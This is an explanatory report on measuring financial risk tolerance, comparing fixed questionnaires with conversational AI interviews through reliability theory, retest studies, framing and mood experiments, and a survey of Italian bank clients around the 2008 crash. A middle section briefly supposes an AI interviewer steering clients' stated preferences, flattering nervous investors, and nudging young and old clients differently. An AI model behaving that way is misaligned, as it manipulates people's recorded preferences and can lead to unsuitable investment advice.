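# Can conversational AI measure people's preferences more reliably than fixed questionnaires?

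## Risk tolerance, questionnaires and what "reliable" means

Risk tolerance is how much financial risk a person is willing to take. Financial advisers ask about it before recommending a portfolio, as do robo-advisers, which use software to build portfolios from a short online form. People now also ask general-purpose AI assistants how much of their savings to hold in stocks. Regulators expect the advice to be suitable, meaning that it follows from what clients say about their goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. The usual instrument is a fixed questionnaire, in which everyone gets the same questions and answer options, in the same wording and order, and the answers are scored by a set rule. The alternative is conversational elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants through a dialogue whose questions depend on earlier answers.

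Suppose an investor with $60,000 in savings tells an adviser in March that she would take average risks for average returns. In September her job, savings and plans are the same, but she says she is not willing to take any financial risk. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested how seven large language models, the systems behind AI chat assistants, respond to changes like this. They described 800 real American households to each model, then replaced only the risk answer with the one the same person gave two years later, keeping age, income and wealth fixed. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For the investor with $60,000, that is roughly $14,000 to $21,000 moved into or out of stocks. The average change across all 800 households, including the many who repeated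 their answer, is called the advice swing, and it was 10 to 16 points.

Her answer may have changed because she grew more cautious over the summer, or because she had a bad morning or read the word "average" differently. An adviser who has only the two completed forms cannot tell which.

### Willingness, capacity and how dangerous the market looks

Grable (2017), in *Financial Risk Tolerance*, a review for investment professionals, distinguishes willingness to take risk from risk capacity, which is how much loss a person can bear given their age, income and wealth. A retired couple may enjoy speculation even though they have no salary to replace losses, and a young surgeon who could easily absorb losses may hate every dip in the market. Grable also distinguishes risk perception, which is how risky an investment looks to the person judging it.

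Of the three, perception is the most likely to have changed between March and September. *From Risk Preferences to Portfolios* (2025), which compares two American survey questions, cites earlier work in which tolerance stayed fairly constant through market swings while perception shifted. If prices fell over the summer, the investor may be just as willing to take a risk of a given size but think that stocks are now riskier. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) warn in *Individual Risk Attitudes* that when a question doesn't specify stakes or odds, people's beliefs about danger can affect how willing they say they are to take risks.

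### The main fixed instruments

The most widely used single question about risk tolerance in American research comes from a survey of household finances that the Federal Reserve runs every three years. The latest round, the *2025 Survey of Consumer Finances* (2026), covers 4,367 families. NORC (2025), which conducts the interviews, prints four statements on a card, and respondents choose the one closest to their view. They can take substantial risks expecting substantial returns, above-average risks for above-average returns, or average risks for average returns, or they can choose "Not willing to take any financial risks". The card does not define "average". The step from average risk to none also looks larger than the others, which is why *From Risk Preferences to Portfolios* treats the answers as categories rather than evenly spaced points.

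Since 2016 the same survey has also asked people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Dohmen and colleagues studied about 22,000 people's answers to a German version that asks about risk in general. They also had a separate representative sample of 450 people give the rating and then choose among lotteries for real money, and the rating predicted those choices. An 11-point scale records finer differences between people than a four-point one, but it also records smaller errors in their answers.

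A third kind of instrument adds up the scores from many questions. In *Financial risk tolerance revisited*, Grable and Lytton (1999) narrowed more than 100 candidate questions to 13 after trials with students and 1,075 university employees. One question asks respondents to imagine being on a television game show and choose between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance at $5,000, a 25% chance at $10,000 and a 5% chance at $100,000. The choices score one to four points. The last option also has the highest average payoff, $5,000, so people may pick it because they like risk or because they calculated the average. Two other questions offer identical final sums, described as a gain in one and a loss in the other. Most people take the sure amount when it is described as a gain and gamble when it is described as a loss. The scale counts both answers, so neither wording alone determines the score.

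Economists often prefer a simple choice between lotteries. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) uses such choices to test language models. In one pair, option A gives even chances of $100 and $200, and option B gives a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. A is worth $150 on average and B $128, so someone who chooses B gives up an average of $22 for a narrower range of outcomes.

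An adviser's choice of instrument matters a good deal. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) reports on 1,507 people who completed 39 measures. Self-ratings and behavioural tasks correlated at only 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### Four procedures called "conversational"

The simplest version is a fixed questionnaire in a chat window. The respondent reads the four statements in a message instead of on a card and types a number, and the next question is the same whatever the answer. There is little reason to expect its measurement error to differ from that of the original questionnaire, except through the change of medium.

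A chat can also keep its questions fixed and offer clarification on request. If an investor asks what "average" risk means, the system explains it, ideally in the same prepared words for everyone who asks. People who do not ask, including those who misread the word without noticing, get no more help than a fixed questionnaire would give them.

With adaptive follow-up questions, the next question depends on the last answer. Grable describes a strict form that psychologists have, in which an opening set of questions gives a first estimate of the person and the test then continues with questions suited to that estimate. An AI system can also compose follow-ups during the conversation, including clarifying questions to find out what an unclear or changed answer means. If the investor were asked in September about her move from "average" to none, she might say that she picked the wrong line, or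 that she meant it.

The least structured procedure is an open interview, in which the person talks about money for twenty minutes without any answer options and a language model then scores the transcript. Error can come from both what the person happened to mention and how the model scored it. Grable describes the corresponding check for human raters, in which two professionals score the same clients from an interview and compare results.

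Only the adaptive and open procedures count as conversational elicitation here, and they give the interviewer more room to influence the answer. Grable and Lytton cite an older argument that questionnaires spare respondents the "subtle influences of the decision analyst" and remove differences between analysts. An interviewer effect is variation in answers that comes from who or what is asking. An AI interviewer can cause one by steering, which means moving a person's stated preference through what it says, asks or leaves out. It can also cause one through sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, an AI might tell an investor who sounds nervous that her nerves are wise, and she might then rate her risk tolerance lower than she would have on paper.

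### True scores and errors

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, splits an answer into two parts:

x = t + e

Here x is the answer, t is the true score, meaning the stable part of the person's answer, and e is momentary error from mood, haste or a misread word. Nobody can observe t. Grable describes it as roughly the average a person would reach over thousands of sittings, if practice changed nothing. As long as error is unrelated to the true score, the variances add up, so var(x) = var(t) + var(e). Reliability is the share of the variation in answers between people that reflects true scores:

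reliability = var(t) / var(x)

Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same people twice. If the errors are independent, the two answers share only the true score t, so their covariance is var(t). Dividing that by var(x) gives the reliability. This is why researchers use the retest correlation, the correlation between the first and second answers, as an estimate of reliability. The estimate is valid only if true scores didn't change and errors were equally large both times. Respondents who remember and repeat their first answers raise the correlation, while real changes of mind lower it. Shifts that everyone shares don't affect it. If a market crash lowered every rating by two points and nothing else changed, the retest correlation would still be perfect.

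Reliability describes a group. For a single client, the standard error of measurement turns it into points on the scale:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Bakshi and colleagues give a retest correlation of 0.54 for a Berlin sample after six months. If we take that as the reliability of a 0–10 rating, and assume that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points across people, the standard error of one answer is 2 × √0.46, or about 1.36 points. Two answers from one person carry separate errors, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.36 × √2, or about 1.9 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about three in ten people would give a second answer more than two points from their first without having changed their minds.

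In a similar example from Grable, an adviser tests a client's risk tolerance every year on a 0–100 scale and gets 75, 71, 82, 69 and 75. With a reliability of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 6 points and the 95% margin about 12, so all five scores are consistent with no change in the client's risk tolerance. A test with a reliability of 0.80 would narrow the margin to 9.

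The same question can be more reliable in one group than in another. In the 0–10 example, the true scores have a variance of 2.16 and the errors 1.84. Suppose the true variance is half as large among the clients of a single firm, who may resemble one another. If the error variance stays the same, reliability falls from 0.54 to 0.37. A chatbot tested on a varied national sample could therefore look better than a form tested on one firm's clients even if the two were equally precise.

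### How a reliable measure can be invalid

A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to. Grable gives five examples of questions that advisory firms use, and the first asks when the client plans to begin taking money out of the portfolio. Someone who retires in twenty years will give the same answer this week and next month, so the question may well be highly reliable, but it measures a time horizon, not a willingness to bear losses. The only one of the five that Grable accepts as a reasonable risk-tolerance question asks what the client would do if stocks lost 57% of their value. Even for that question, he notes that there is little evidence that people forecast their own behaviour well.

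One test of validity is whether scores predict later behaviour, such as whether clients with low scores sell when the market drops. By the standards Grable quotes, a correlation with behaviour above 0.35 is useful. That threshold is modest because much besides attitude shapes a portfolio; for reliability, he wants at least 0.70. Another test is agreement with an established measure. The four-statement survey question correlated at 0.54 with Grable and Lytton's 13 items. *Assessing the Concurrent Validity of the SCF Risk Tolerance Question* (Grable and Lytton, 2001) suggests that the question may reflect investment choice attitudes or experience more than the full range of risk tolerance.

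But noise could explain much of that gap. The expected correlation between two measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The scale has a reliability of 0.75, and Bakshi and colleagues obtained 0.47 for the single question over two years. The maximum is therefore about 0.59, close to the observed correlation of 0.54. This calculation is rough because the two reliabilities come from different samples and methods.

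The danger for conversational measures is that the interviewer may influence a client the same way each time. An AI interviewer might, for example, nudge young clients towards bold answers and old clients towards cautious ones. A client's age hardly changes between two interviews, so the nudge would be the same both times, and in the true-score model it would be part of t. The retest correlation could rise even as the score reflected the client's age more and their willingness to take risks less.

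### What asking more does by itself

The surest way to raise reliability is to ask more questions. When an adviser adds up k answers, the true score enters the total k times over, while independent errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result, with ρ for the reliability of one question:

reliability of k questions = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Bakshi and colleagues apply the Spearman-Brown formula to the four-statement question. Three parallel items with a reliability of 0.47 each would have a combined reliability of 0.73 (1.41 / 1.94), and ten would reach 0.90. Each added item helps less than the one before. Grable cites a 15-item scale with a reliability of 0.71 that would need ten more items to reach 0.80, and clients tire of long forms.

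Parallel items must share one true score and have equally large, unrelated errors, which is a demanding condition. Grable and Lytton's 13 questions, which range from game shows to gold mines, have a reliability of 0.75 by Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly answers given in one sitting correlate. *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale*, a retrospective on 160,279 sets of answers, puts it at 0.77. Applied in reverse to 0.75, the formula implies a reliability of only about 0.19 for the average item, so thirteen varied questions do about as well as three parallel ones would.

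Errors within one sitting are also usually related, because a bad mood affects every answer that day. In the 0–10 example, suppose that half of the error variance is shared by all answers given on the same day. Asking more questions that day then averages out only the other half, so reliability across days cannot exceed 0.70 however long the session lasts.

All this applies to a chat as much as to a form. A conversation that draws out ten usable answers should measure preferences more reliably than a single tick-box, even if the AI has no skill as an interviewer, because it asks more questions. A fair comparison would use a fixed questionnaire with as many questions, answered on as many days.

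## Studies that ask the same people again, or in several ways

In 2009, interviewers for the Survey of Consumer Finances returned to the households they had questioned in 2007 and read them the same four statements about financial risk. Because one partner may answer for a couple, Bakshi and colleagues kept only the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times. The retest correlation was 0.47 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.50), and 41% of people chose a different statement in 2009. Most of them moved to a neighbouring statement, but 7.5% of the whole sample moved at least two steps, for example from above-average risk to none.

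The average answer rose only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4. If everyone who changed their answer had moved in the same direction, the average would have shifted by nearly half a point. Most of the changes must therefore have cancelled out, so they don't show up in the averages.

Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found a similar pattern in Athens. They sent questionnaires home with schoolchildren in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Between 61 and 80 parents and other carers, depending on the question, answered all three times. One question asked how much of a €100,000 prize they would put into a lottery with an even chance of doubling the money or losing half of it. The spread of answers across the group was much the same each year, but some measures were unstable for individuals. The group result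 is fairly weak evidence because the yearly comparisons included people who had answered only once, and a small shift could easily go undetected in samples of 106 to 130 people.

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two American interviews, so some of those changes were surely real. There was no such crisis during the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, a laboratory project in Switzerland and Germany. In Berlin, 109 of the participants gave the 0–10 rating of financial risk-taking twice, six months apart. Bakshi and colleagues calculate a retest correlation of 0.54 for this group and 0.57 for all 171 people retested in Berlin or Basel. In the Berlin group, a third changed their rating by at least two points, and one in six by at least three.

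With only 109 people, the 95% interval around 0.54 runs from about 0.39 to 0.66. The two studies therefore don't show that the 0–10 rating is steadier than the four statements, or that answers change less over a calm half-year than over two years that include a crash.

Nor can either retest separate error from a real change of mind. In the earlier worked example, error alone moved about three in ten people by more than two points, which is close to what happened in Berlin. It is tempting to conclude that the Berlin participants never changed their minds. But the spread of the differences between two answers depends only on the spread of the answers themselves and on their correlation r:

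var(x₂ − x₁) = 2 × var(x) × (1 − r)

The formula gives the same result whether people misread the question, were in a bad mood, or thought carefully and became more cautious. To learn the cause, researchers need a different kind of study, such as an experiment that varies the wording or the respondent's mood.

### Thirty-nine measures in one day

The Berlin retest was a small part of the 39-measure project that Mata and colleagues describe. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in the laboratory. The participants did eight behavioural tasks, most for real money, and then filled in questionnaires in the afternoon. In one task they pumped up a simulated balloon, and in others they chose between lotteries. Of the 39 measures, 22 concerned stated attitudes, eight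 concerned how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and nine came from the tasks.

People's answers about themselves were more stable over six months than their behaviour in tasks with money at stake, although the usual argument for such tasks is that people can say anything when nothing depends on it. The attitude measures had an average retest correlation of 0.68 and the frequency measures 0.65, against 0.46 for the tasks. Frey and colleagues also found that, relative to their averages, attitude scores varied about as much between people as task scores did, so the stability of the attitude measures did not come from questions so bland that everyone answered alike. The 0.68 is higher than the 0.54 for the single financial rating, partly because many of the attitude measures add up answers to several questions.

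Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, which they call R, as psychologists look for general intelligence behind many separate tests. Their statistical model splits each measure into a part shared with all the others, a part shared with a narrower group (such as the questions about money) and a remainder. The two shared parts together explained 31% of the variation, and R made up 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R was present in attitudes and reported habits, but hardly at all in the tasks. When they kept only the 13 measures most strongly linked to the factors, no tasks remained.

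R had a retest correlation of 0.85, far above that of a typical single measure, partly because it pools many answers. Frey and colleagues argue that pooling alone does not guarantee a high retest correlation, because combining several lottery tasks into one factor brought little improvement. They take R's high correlation as a sign that it is a lasting trait.

R's stability of 0.85 is only partly reassuring for a financial adviser, because R covers willingness to take risks in general, including in sport and with one's health. Financial risk-taking had a separate factor, which, like the other narrower factors, was substantially less stable than R. An interviewer who gets people talking about motorbikes and career changes may end up with a steady score that is a poor guide to how they feel about losing money. The study also included nobody near retirement.

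### Twenty lotteries instead of one

Choice tasks can do much better than 0.46. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, gave 144 students in Maastricht 20 lotteries, such as an even chance of €12 or nothing. For each lottery, the student went down a list of 20 sure amounts and marked where the lottery became the better deal. That point gives the certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student finds as good as the lottery. At the end, the experimenters drew one decision at random and paid it out.

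From the 20 certainty equivalents they estimated two numbers per student, α and γ:

value of x euros = x^α

weight given to a probability p = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

When α is below 1, each extra euro adds less value than the one before, which makes a person cautious. When γ is below 1, the person gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The median α was 0.746 and the median γ was 0.413. Someone with those values would swap the even chance of €12, worth €6 on average, for about €3.80.

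Fifty-three of the students came back five to ten weeks later, without knowing that they would face the same experiment. The retest correlation was 0.77 for α and 0.73 for γ. The students' self-ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 had retest correlations of 0.81 for risk in general and 0.68 for financial investments. The lottery estimates were therefore roughly as stable as the self-ratings in this study, but they required 20 lotteries. The certainty equivalents for individual lotteries had retest correlations of only 0.36 to 0.68.

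The conditions also favoured consistent answers. Three quarters of the students came from the business and economics school, the gap was short, and the software allowed only one switching point per list, so nobody could contradict themselves within a list.

Wölbert and Riedl also estimated α separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered lotteries, and on the first day the two estimates correlated at 0.82. By the Spearman–Brown formula, all 20 lotteries together would have a reliability of about 0.90 within that day. The correlation between estimates made weeks apart was lower, at 0.77. The gap of 0.13 would reflect variation that lasted through one session but not until the next, which could come from a mood, a rule of thumb the student adopted that day, or a real change. The size of the gap is very uncertain, because with 53 people the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation is roughly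 0.63 to 0.86.

The design is still worth copying because giving two half-tests on each day lets researchers separate slips within a sitting from changes between sittings. They can't do that by asking a single question twice. Researchers could split the answers from a chat into halves in the same way.

### How agreement fades over twenty years

Retests at many different intervals are another way to tell error from change. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found 101 surveys that follow the same people over time and could use 33 of them. Those 33 covered 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. From the individual records, they calculated 74,264 retest correlations over gaps of up to 20 years, separately for men and women and for each ten-year age group.

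To these they fitted a curve that gives the expected correlation after t years:

r(t) = rel × (1 + change × (sᵗ − 1))

Here rel is the reliability, change is the share of the reliable variation that comes from things that can change, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. If researchers could ask again before anything had time to change, the gap would be zero, sᵗ would be 1, and the correlation would equal rel. As the gap grows, sᵗ approaches zero and the correlation levels off at rel × (1 − change).

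Suppose rel is 0.61, change is 0.4 and s is 0.8 (the last two numbers are invented). The correlation would start at 0.61, fall to 0.52 after two years and settle at about 0.37. Error lowers the whole curve, and real change makes it fall over time. The method assumes that the curve keeps this shape down to a gap of zero between surveys, and it still counts short-lived changes, such as a bad week, as error.

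The results for the three types of measure were as follows. The last column gives the average correlation between different measures of the same type.

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Agreement within type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the last seven days | 0.60 | 0.21 |
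| Behavioural task | Percentage of risky choices among lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The figure for behavioural tasks is based on only 1,674 of the correlations, but its 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.34 is well below the interval for stated willingness, 0.52 to 0.70. Tasks were less reliable than even people's reports of their emotions, which would be expected to change from day to day. Investment tasks were slightly more reliable than the rest, at 0.33. The figures for reported frequencies ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. Stated willingness was slightly less stable than the major personality traits, and most stable in middle age.

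Wölbert and Riedl's 0.77 looks like the exception next to these numbers. Pooling can't fully explain why it is so high, because most of the behavioural measures Bagaïni and colleagues collected also consist of several trials. Even so, within each type of measure, those with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one.

The curve also allows a rough estimate of how much of the movement in the American retest was error. If the four statements had the average reliability for stated willingness, 0.61, error would make up 39% of the variation in a single answer. The fall from 0.61 to 0.47 would reflect two years of real change, including any caused by the crisis. Error would therefore be almost three times as large as real change. A question with only four answer options may well be less reliable than average, and error would then account for even more of the movement.

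### Cautious by one method, bold by another

A person can answer each of two measures consistently over time and still look cautious on one and bold on the other. Bagaïni and colleagues calculated 65,432 correlations between pairs of measures that the same people had completed, and the average was 0.17. People's stated willingness to take risks correlated at 0.15 with their behaviour in tasks and at 0.06 with how often they reported taking risks. Reported frequency and task behaviour correlated at only 0.02.

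Noise explains part of this. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the maximum that the two reliabilities allow. For stated willingness and behavioural tasks, that gives

0.15 / √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.38

which is a good deal higher but still far from 1. Frey and colleagues made the correction for each pair of their 39 measures. The correlations rose substantially, and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. They warn against leaning on the corrected figures, since dividing by a low reliability can inflate a correlation wildly, and they cite advice to correct only when both reliabilities are at least 0.7.

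Bagaïni and colleagues report that differences in reliability explain less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agree. So more reliable pairs did not agree noticeably better, although noise can still lower the agreement of all pairs. Whether the two measures concern the same area of life explains 11.2% of the variation, and whether they are of the same type explains 7.5%. Some disagreement is also expected because, for example, people without a car have little opportunity to drive dangerously, whatever their attitude.

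The same correction applies when researchers test whether a risk question predicts behaviour. Suppose people's true risk tolerance correlated at 0.40 with the share of their investments held in stocks. A question with a reliability of 0.54 would show a correlation of only 0.29, below the 0.35 needed to count as useful under Grable's standards. A researcher might then discard a question that is noisy but measures the right thing. Correcting for measurement error recovers the true correlation across a population, but it doesn't help an adviser, who has only one client's answer and can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

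Even methods of the same general type can rank people differently, which Pedroni and colleagues (2017) called the "risk elicitation puzzle". They compared six choice tasks and found that people's choices still varied substantially from task to task after allowing for measurement error and skill with numbers, according to *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020).

Holzmeister and Stefan studied whether people notice when their choices show different attitudes to risk in different tasks. They gave 198 students in Innsbruck four tasks in random order and paid them for one. In the first, students collected boxes from a set of 100, at €0.50 each, knowing that one box hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. Stopping at 50 boxes gives the highest average payoff, and cautious people stop earlier. In the second task, students chose between a lottery and each of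 a list of sure amounts. In the third, they chose between the two lotteries in each of a list of pairs. In the fourth, they chose one of six options, ranging from a certain €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing.

A student's choices in two tasks fit the same degree of risk aversion in fewer than half of the comparisons, which is about as inconsistent as choices drawn at random from everyone's answers. But when the students judged how risky their own choices had been, their judgements matched the differences between tasks. They seem to have known that they were taking more risk in some tasks than in others, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

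Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022), in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, lean towards confusion as the reason methods disagree. They tested three methods of measuring risk preferences on 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers, whose average age was 59. The first was a single choice among four pensions, each with a better and a worse outcome. The second was a series of five choices between a risky and a safer pension. In the third, members divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. Results from the first two methods were moderately correlated, at 0.46. The third had a correlation of only 0.01 with each of the others.

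The levels of risk aversion also differed. The median results can be converted into the guaranteed monthly pension that a typical member would accept in place of an even chance of €1,000 or €2,000 a month. This is about €1,260 by the first method, €1,150 by the second and €1,480 by the third. Since the average payout is €1,500, the same membership looks very cautious by the second method and almost indifferent to risk by the third.

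In a simulation, Goossens and colleagues reproduced this much disagreement by having half of the people answer each method at random. Random answering would therefore be enough to produce the pattern, but the simulation doesn't show that people did answer at random, and the typical member reported being fairly sure of their answers. The third method also differs from the others because both of its payments are certain. It infers risk aversion from how people spread money over time, so a near-zero correlation may mean that it measures something else.

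*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices, in which people pick between options, with valuations, in which they put a price on an option. Choices made people look more risk-averse than valuations did in about half of the groupings it examined and less risk-averse in the rest, so neither method consistently produces more cautious answers. Any test of whether preferences are stable across methods also needs assumptions about how noisy the answers are and how much people differ, so preferences may fail the test because those assumptions are wrong.

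This is a problem for an AI interviewer that chooses its own questions. If it asked a client in March how she feels about losses and in September which of two lotteries she would take, her score could change a great deal even though her preferences had not. A fixed questionnaire at least measures the same mixture of things each time, whatever that mixture is.

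## Experiments on wording and mood, and surveys taken through market crashes

Researchers can test the effects of wording by randomly giving people different versions of a question, and the effects of mood by showing half of them a frightening film. They can't randomly expose people to a stock market crash, so they compare answers from before and after one and try to rule out other explanations for any change.

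An adviser's response to the investor who accepted average risks in March and none in September should depend on why her answer changed. If the September form described the same choice in different words, and the new wording changed her answer, the change is error and her portfolio should stay as it was. If she lost her job, her risk capacity fell and she may well have become less willing to take risks too, so the new answer may reflect a real change. If the market crashed, she may be frightened for a few weeks, permanently more cautious, or as willing as before to take risks but less hopeful about stocks.

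### The same deaths, described as lives saved

The best-known experiment on wording comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), and Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reprints the problem they used. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and they chose between two programmes to fight it. Each person read only one of these versions:

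| Version | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will |
| Losses | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will |

Both versions describe the same outcomes, because if 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die. The two programmes save the same number of lives on average. People may reasonably prefer either one, but the description shouldn't affect their choice. About 70% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, compared with 20% when they read about deaths.

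The usual effect is smaller than this 50-point gap. Gaines cites a joint replication by 36 teams that found an effect roughly 53% to 67% as large. Across more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four attempts to repeat the experiment, all successful.

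Gaines's own attempt to reproduce the effect failed. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans how to loosen pandemic restrictions, with 600 deaths a week at stake in their state. Describing the options as gains or losses changed their choices by only about 5 points, which could easily be chance. The gain version may have weakened the effect by describing 200 "of those 600 people" as saved, which reminded respondents of the other 400, but his results differed from the original mainly in the loss version, which had no such reminder. Most of the 11 other estimates from that year were at least as large as the 36-team result, so the effect is real, though a researcher can't count on it in every survey.

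A third group in Gaines's survey read both descriptions together and chose the sure option more often than either of the other groups, so showing both may not be a neutral way to ask.

Wording effects like these cannot explain the retest changes in the previous section, because people there read the same question both times. A fixed questionnaire that describes investments in terms of losses may make respondents look bolder or more cautious than they are, but it does so each time, which harms validity rather than reliability.

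A chatbot that composes its own questions could add noise through the same effect. In March it might ask about a fund with an 80% chance of not losing money, and in September about one with a 20% chance of a loss. The disease problems give a rough estimate of this noise. If the sure option scores 1 and the risky one 0, and the chatbot picks one of the two descriptions at random each time, the average answer is 0.52 and the variance is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25. The averages for the two descriptions lie 0.11 above and below 0.52, which contributes a variance of 0.11², or 0.012. The choice of description would therefore cause about 5% of the variation in answers.

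This is small next to the 39% error that Bagaïni and colleagues' figures imply for a single self-rating, although the two kinds of question aren't directly comparable. It still matters for individual clients, because at least 22 in every 100 people would choose differently after reading the other description. An AI interviewer can also vary other things between conversations, such as the size of the stakes, the time horizon and the order of the questions, and each could add error.

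How people are asked also affects whether they follow the advice. Investors are more willing to let an advisory tool decide for them when the risk profile it assigns seems suitable, and a profile seems more suitable when the method behind it resembles how they make decisions. A profile can seem suitable without being accurate, so an AI interviewer could win more trust than a form without measuring risk tolerance any better.

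### Horror films, electric shocks and good moods

In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017) tested how far fear alone makes people cautious, using 249 students at Northwestern University. About half first watched a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. All the students then answered questions about risk. One asked what sure amount they would take instead of an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. The lottery is worth $5,000 on average, so a student who would settle for $3,000 gives up $2,000 to avoid the risk. This $2,000 is the risk premium, which is larger for more cautious people.

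The students who had seen the film had an average risk premium $672, or 27%, higher than the rest. The whole difference came from those who disliked horror films. They averaged $3,256 with the film and $2,124 without it, while students who didn't mind the genre averaged about $2,436 either way. The stakes were imaginary, since every student received $5 whatever they answered. Guiso and colleagues left out 27 students who stopped the film within the first minute. These were probably the most easily frightened, so the true effect may be larger.

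*Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made investment decisions while expecting random electric shocks. The shocks were painful in some rounds and mild in others. The same people took less risk in the painful rounds, and the expectation of pain caused the difference rather than the shock itself.

Other experiments found the opposite or no role for fear. Conte, Levati and Nardi (2018), in *Risk Preferences and the Role of Emotions*, induced joviality, sadness, fear and anger, and all four made people less averse to risk. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed 186 students in Nottingham one of three clips: a wildlife documentary, a scene from *The Shining*, or old news reports about people dying from infected beef. The students then priced two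 lotteries with a real prize of £12, one with even odds and one with unknown odds. The upsetting clips affected only the men's prices. The effect was stronger for the news reports than for the horror film, and stronger for unknown odds than for known odds. *The Shining* did frighten the students, but those who reported more fear did not price the lotteries differently. There were fewer than 30 men per clip on average, so the difference between men and women could be due to chance.

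General mood may affect risk-taking more than any one emotion does. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people and found no sign that fear made them cautious. In the experiments that changed people's overall mood, those who felt better took more risk. This is a correlation, so something else about cheerful people may explain it.

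Even if the horror-film result is right, moods of this strength would cause little of the noise in a retest. Guiso and colleagues asked clients of an Italian bank the same lottery question, and the clients' risk premiums had a standard deviation of about €3,000. If students' answers vary as much, the film moved their average by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. If half of all respondents were as frightened as these students on any given day, their fear would account for only about 1% of the variation in answers, by the calculation used above for wording.

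But the average effect may understate what happens to individuals. If bad news makes some people timid and others reckless, the shifts cancel out in the average but still appear as error in a retest. A better study would record each person's mood at both the test and the retest, and check whether changes in mood correlate with changes in their answers.

The film studies measured people soon after the clip ended, so they don't show whether any effect would last until the next day. For an adviser who plans years ahead, a passing mood is a source of measurement error, however strongly the client feels it. Moods can also change while a person's underlying risk preference stays stable. Mata and colleagues compare risk preference with intelligence, on which people keep much the same rank for decades even though lack of sleep can sharply lower their performance.

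### What a crash can change

To separate preferences from beliefs about the market, Guiso and colleagues use a standard formula from the economist Robert Merton for the share of savings that an investor should hold in stocks:

share in stocks = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

The expected extra return is how much more the investor expects to earn from stocks than from a safe account. The variance measures how widely she expects returns to swing. Suppose she expects an extra 5% a year with a variance of 0.04, and her risk aversion is 2.5. The formula gives 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04), or 0.5, so half her savings should be in stocks.

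Suppose that after a crash she wants only a quarter in stocks. Her preferences may have changed, with her risk aversion doubling to 5. Or her beliefs may have changed, so that she expects an extra return of only 2.5% or thinks the variance has risen to 0.08. She would ask for the same portfolio in all three cases.

Her answer to a question about "average risks for average returns" can't distinguish these cases either. A lottery question gives the odds, so her views on stocks shouldn't affect her answer. An interviewer who asks both questions, and what return she expects, has some chance of telling a changed preference from a changed belief.

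### Italian bank clients in 2007 and 2009

The Italian study used all three kinds of question. In the summer of 2007, a large bank surveyed 1,686 clients who each held at least €10,000 there. Guiso and colleagues had the same survey company phone them again in June 2009, and 666 agreed to take part. The callers repeated two risk questions word for word. One was the lottery with an even chance of winning €10,000. The other offered four combinations of risk and return, the most cautious being "low return and no risk".

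The share of clients who chose this most cautious option rose from 16% to 43%, and the average risk premium for the lottery rose from under €1,000 to about €2,200. Most changes were toward caution. Among clients who had chosen the second most cautious option in 2007, 44% moved to the no-risk option and fewer than 10% moved to a riskier one. Both surveys took place in the same season, so day length, which some researchers link to risk taking, cannot explain the shift.

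Investment losses don't explain the change either. For 295 clients who had lost no money during the crash, the average premium rose from €649 to €2,260, about as much as for everyone else. Retired people with state-backed pensions and government employees with secure jobs became at least as cautious as the rest. If fear for their income had driven the change, these groups should have reacted less.

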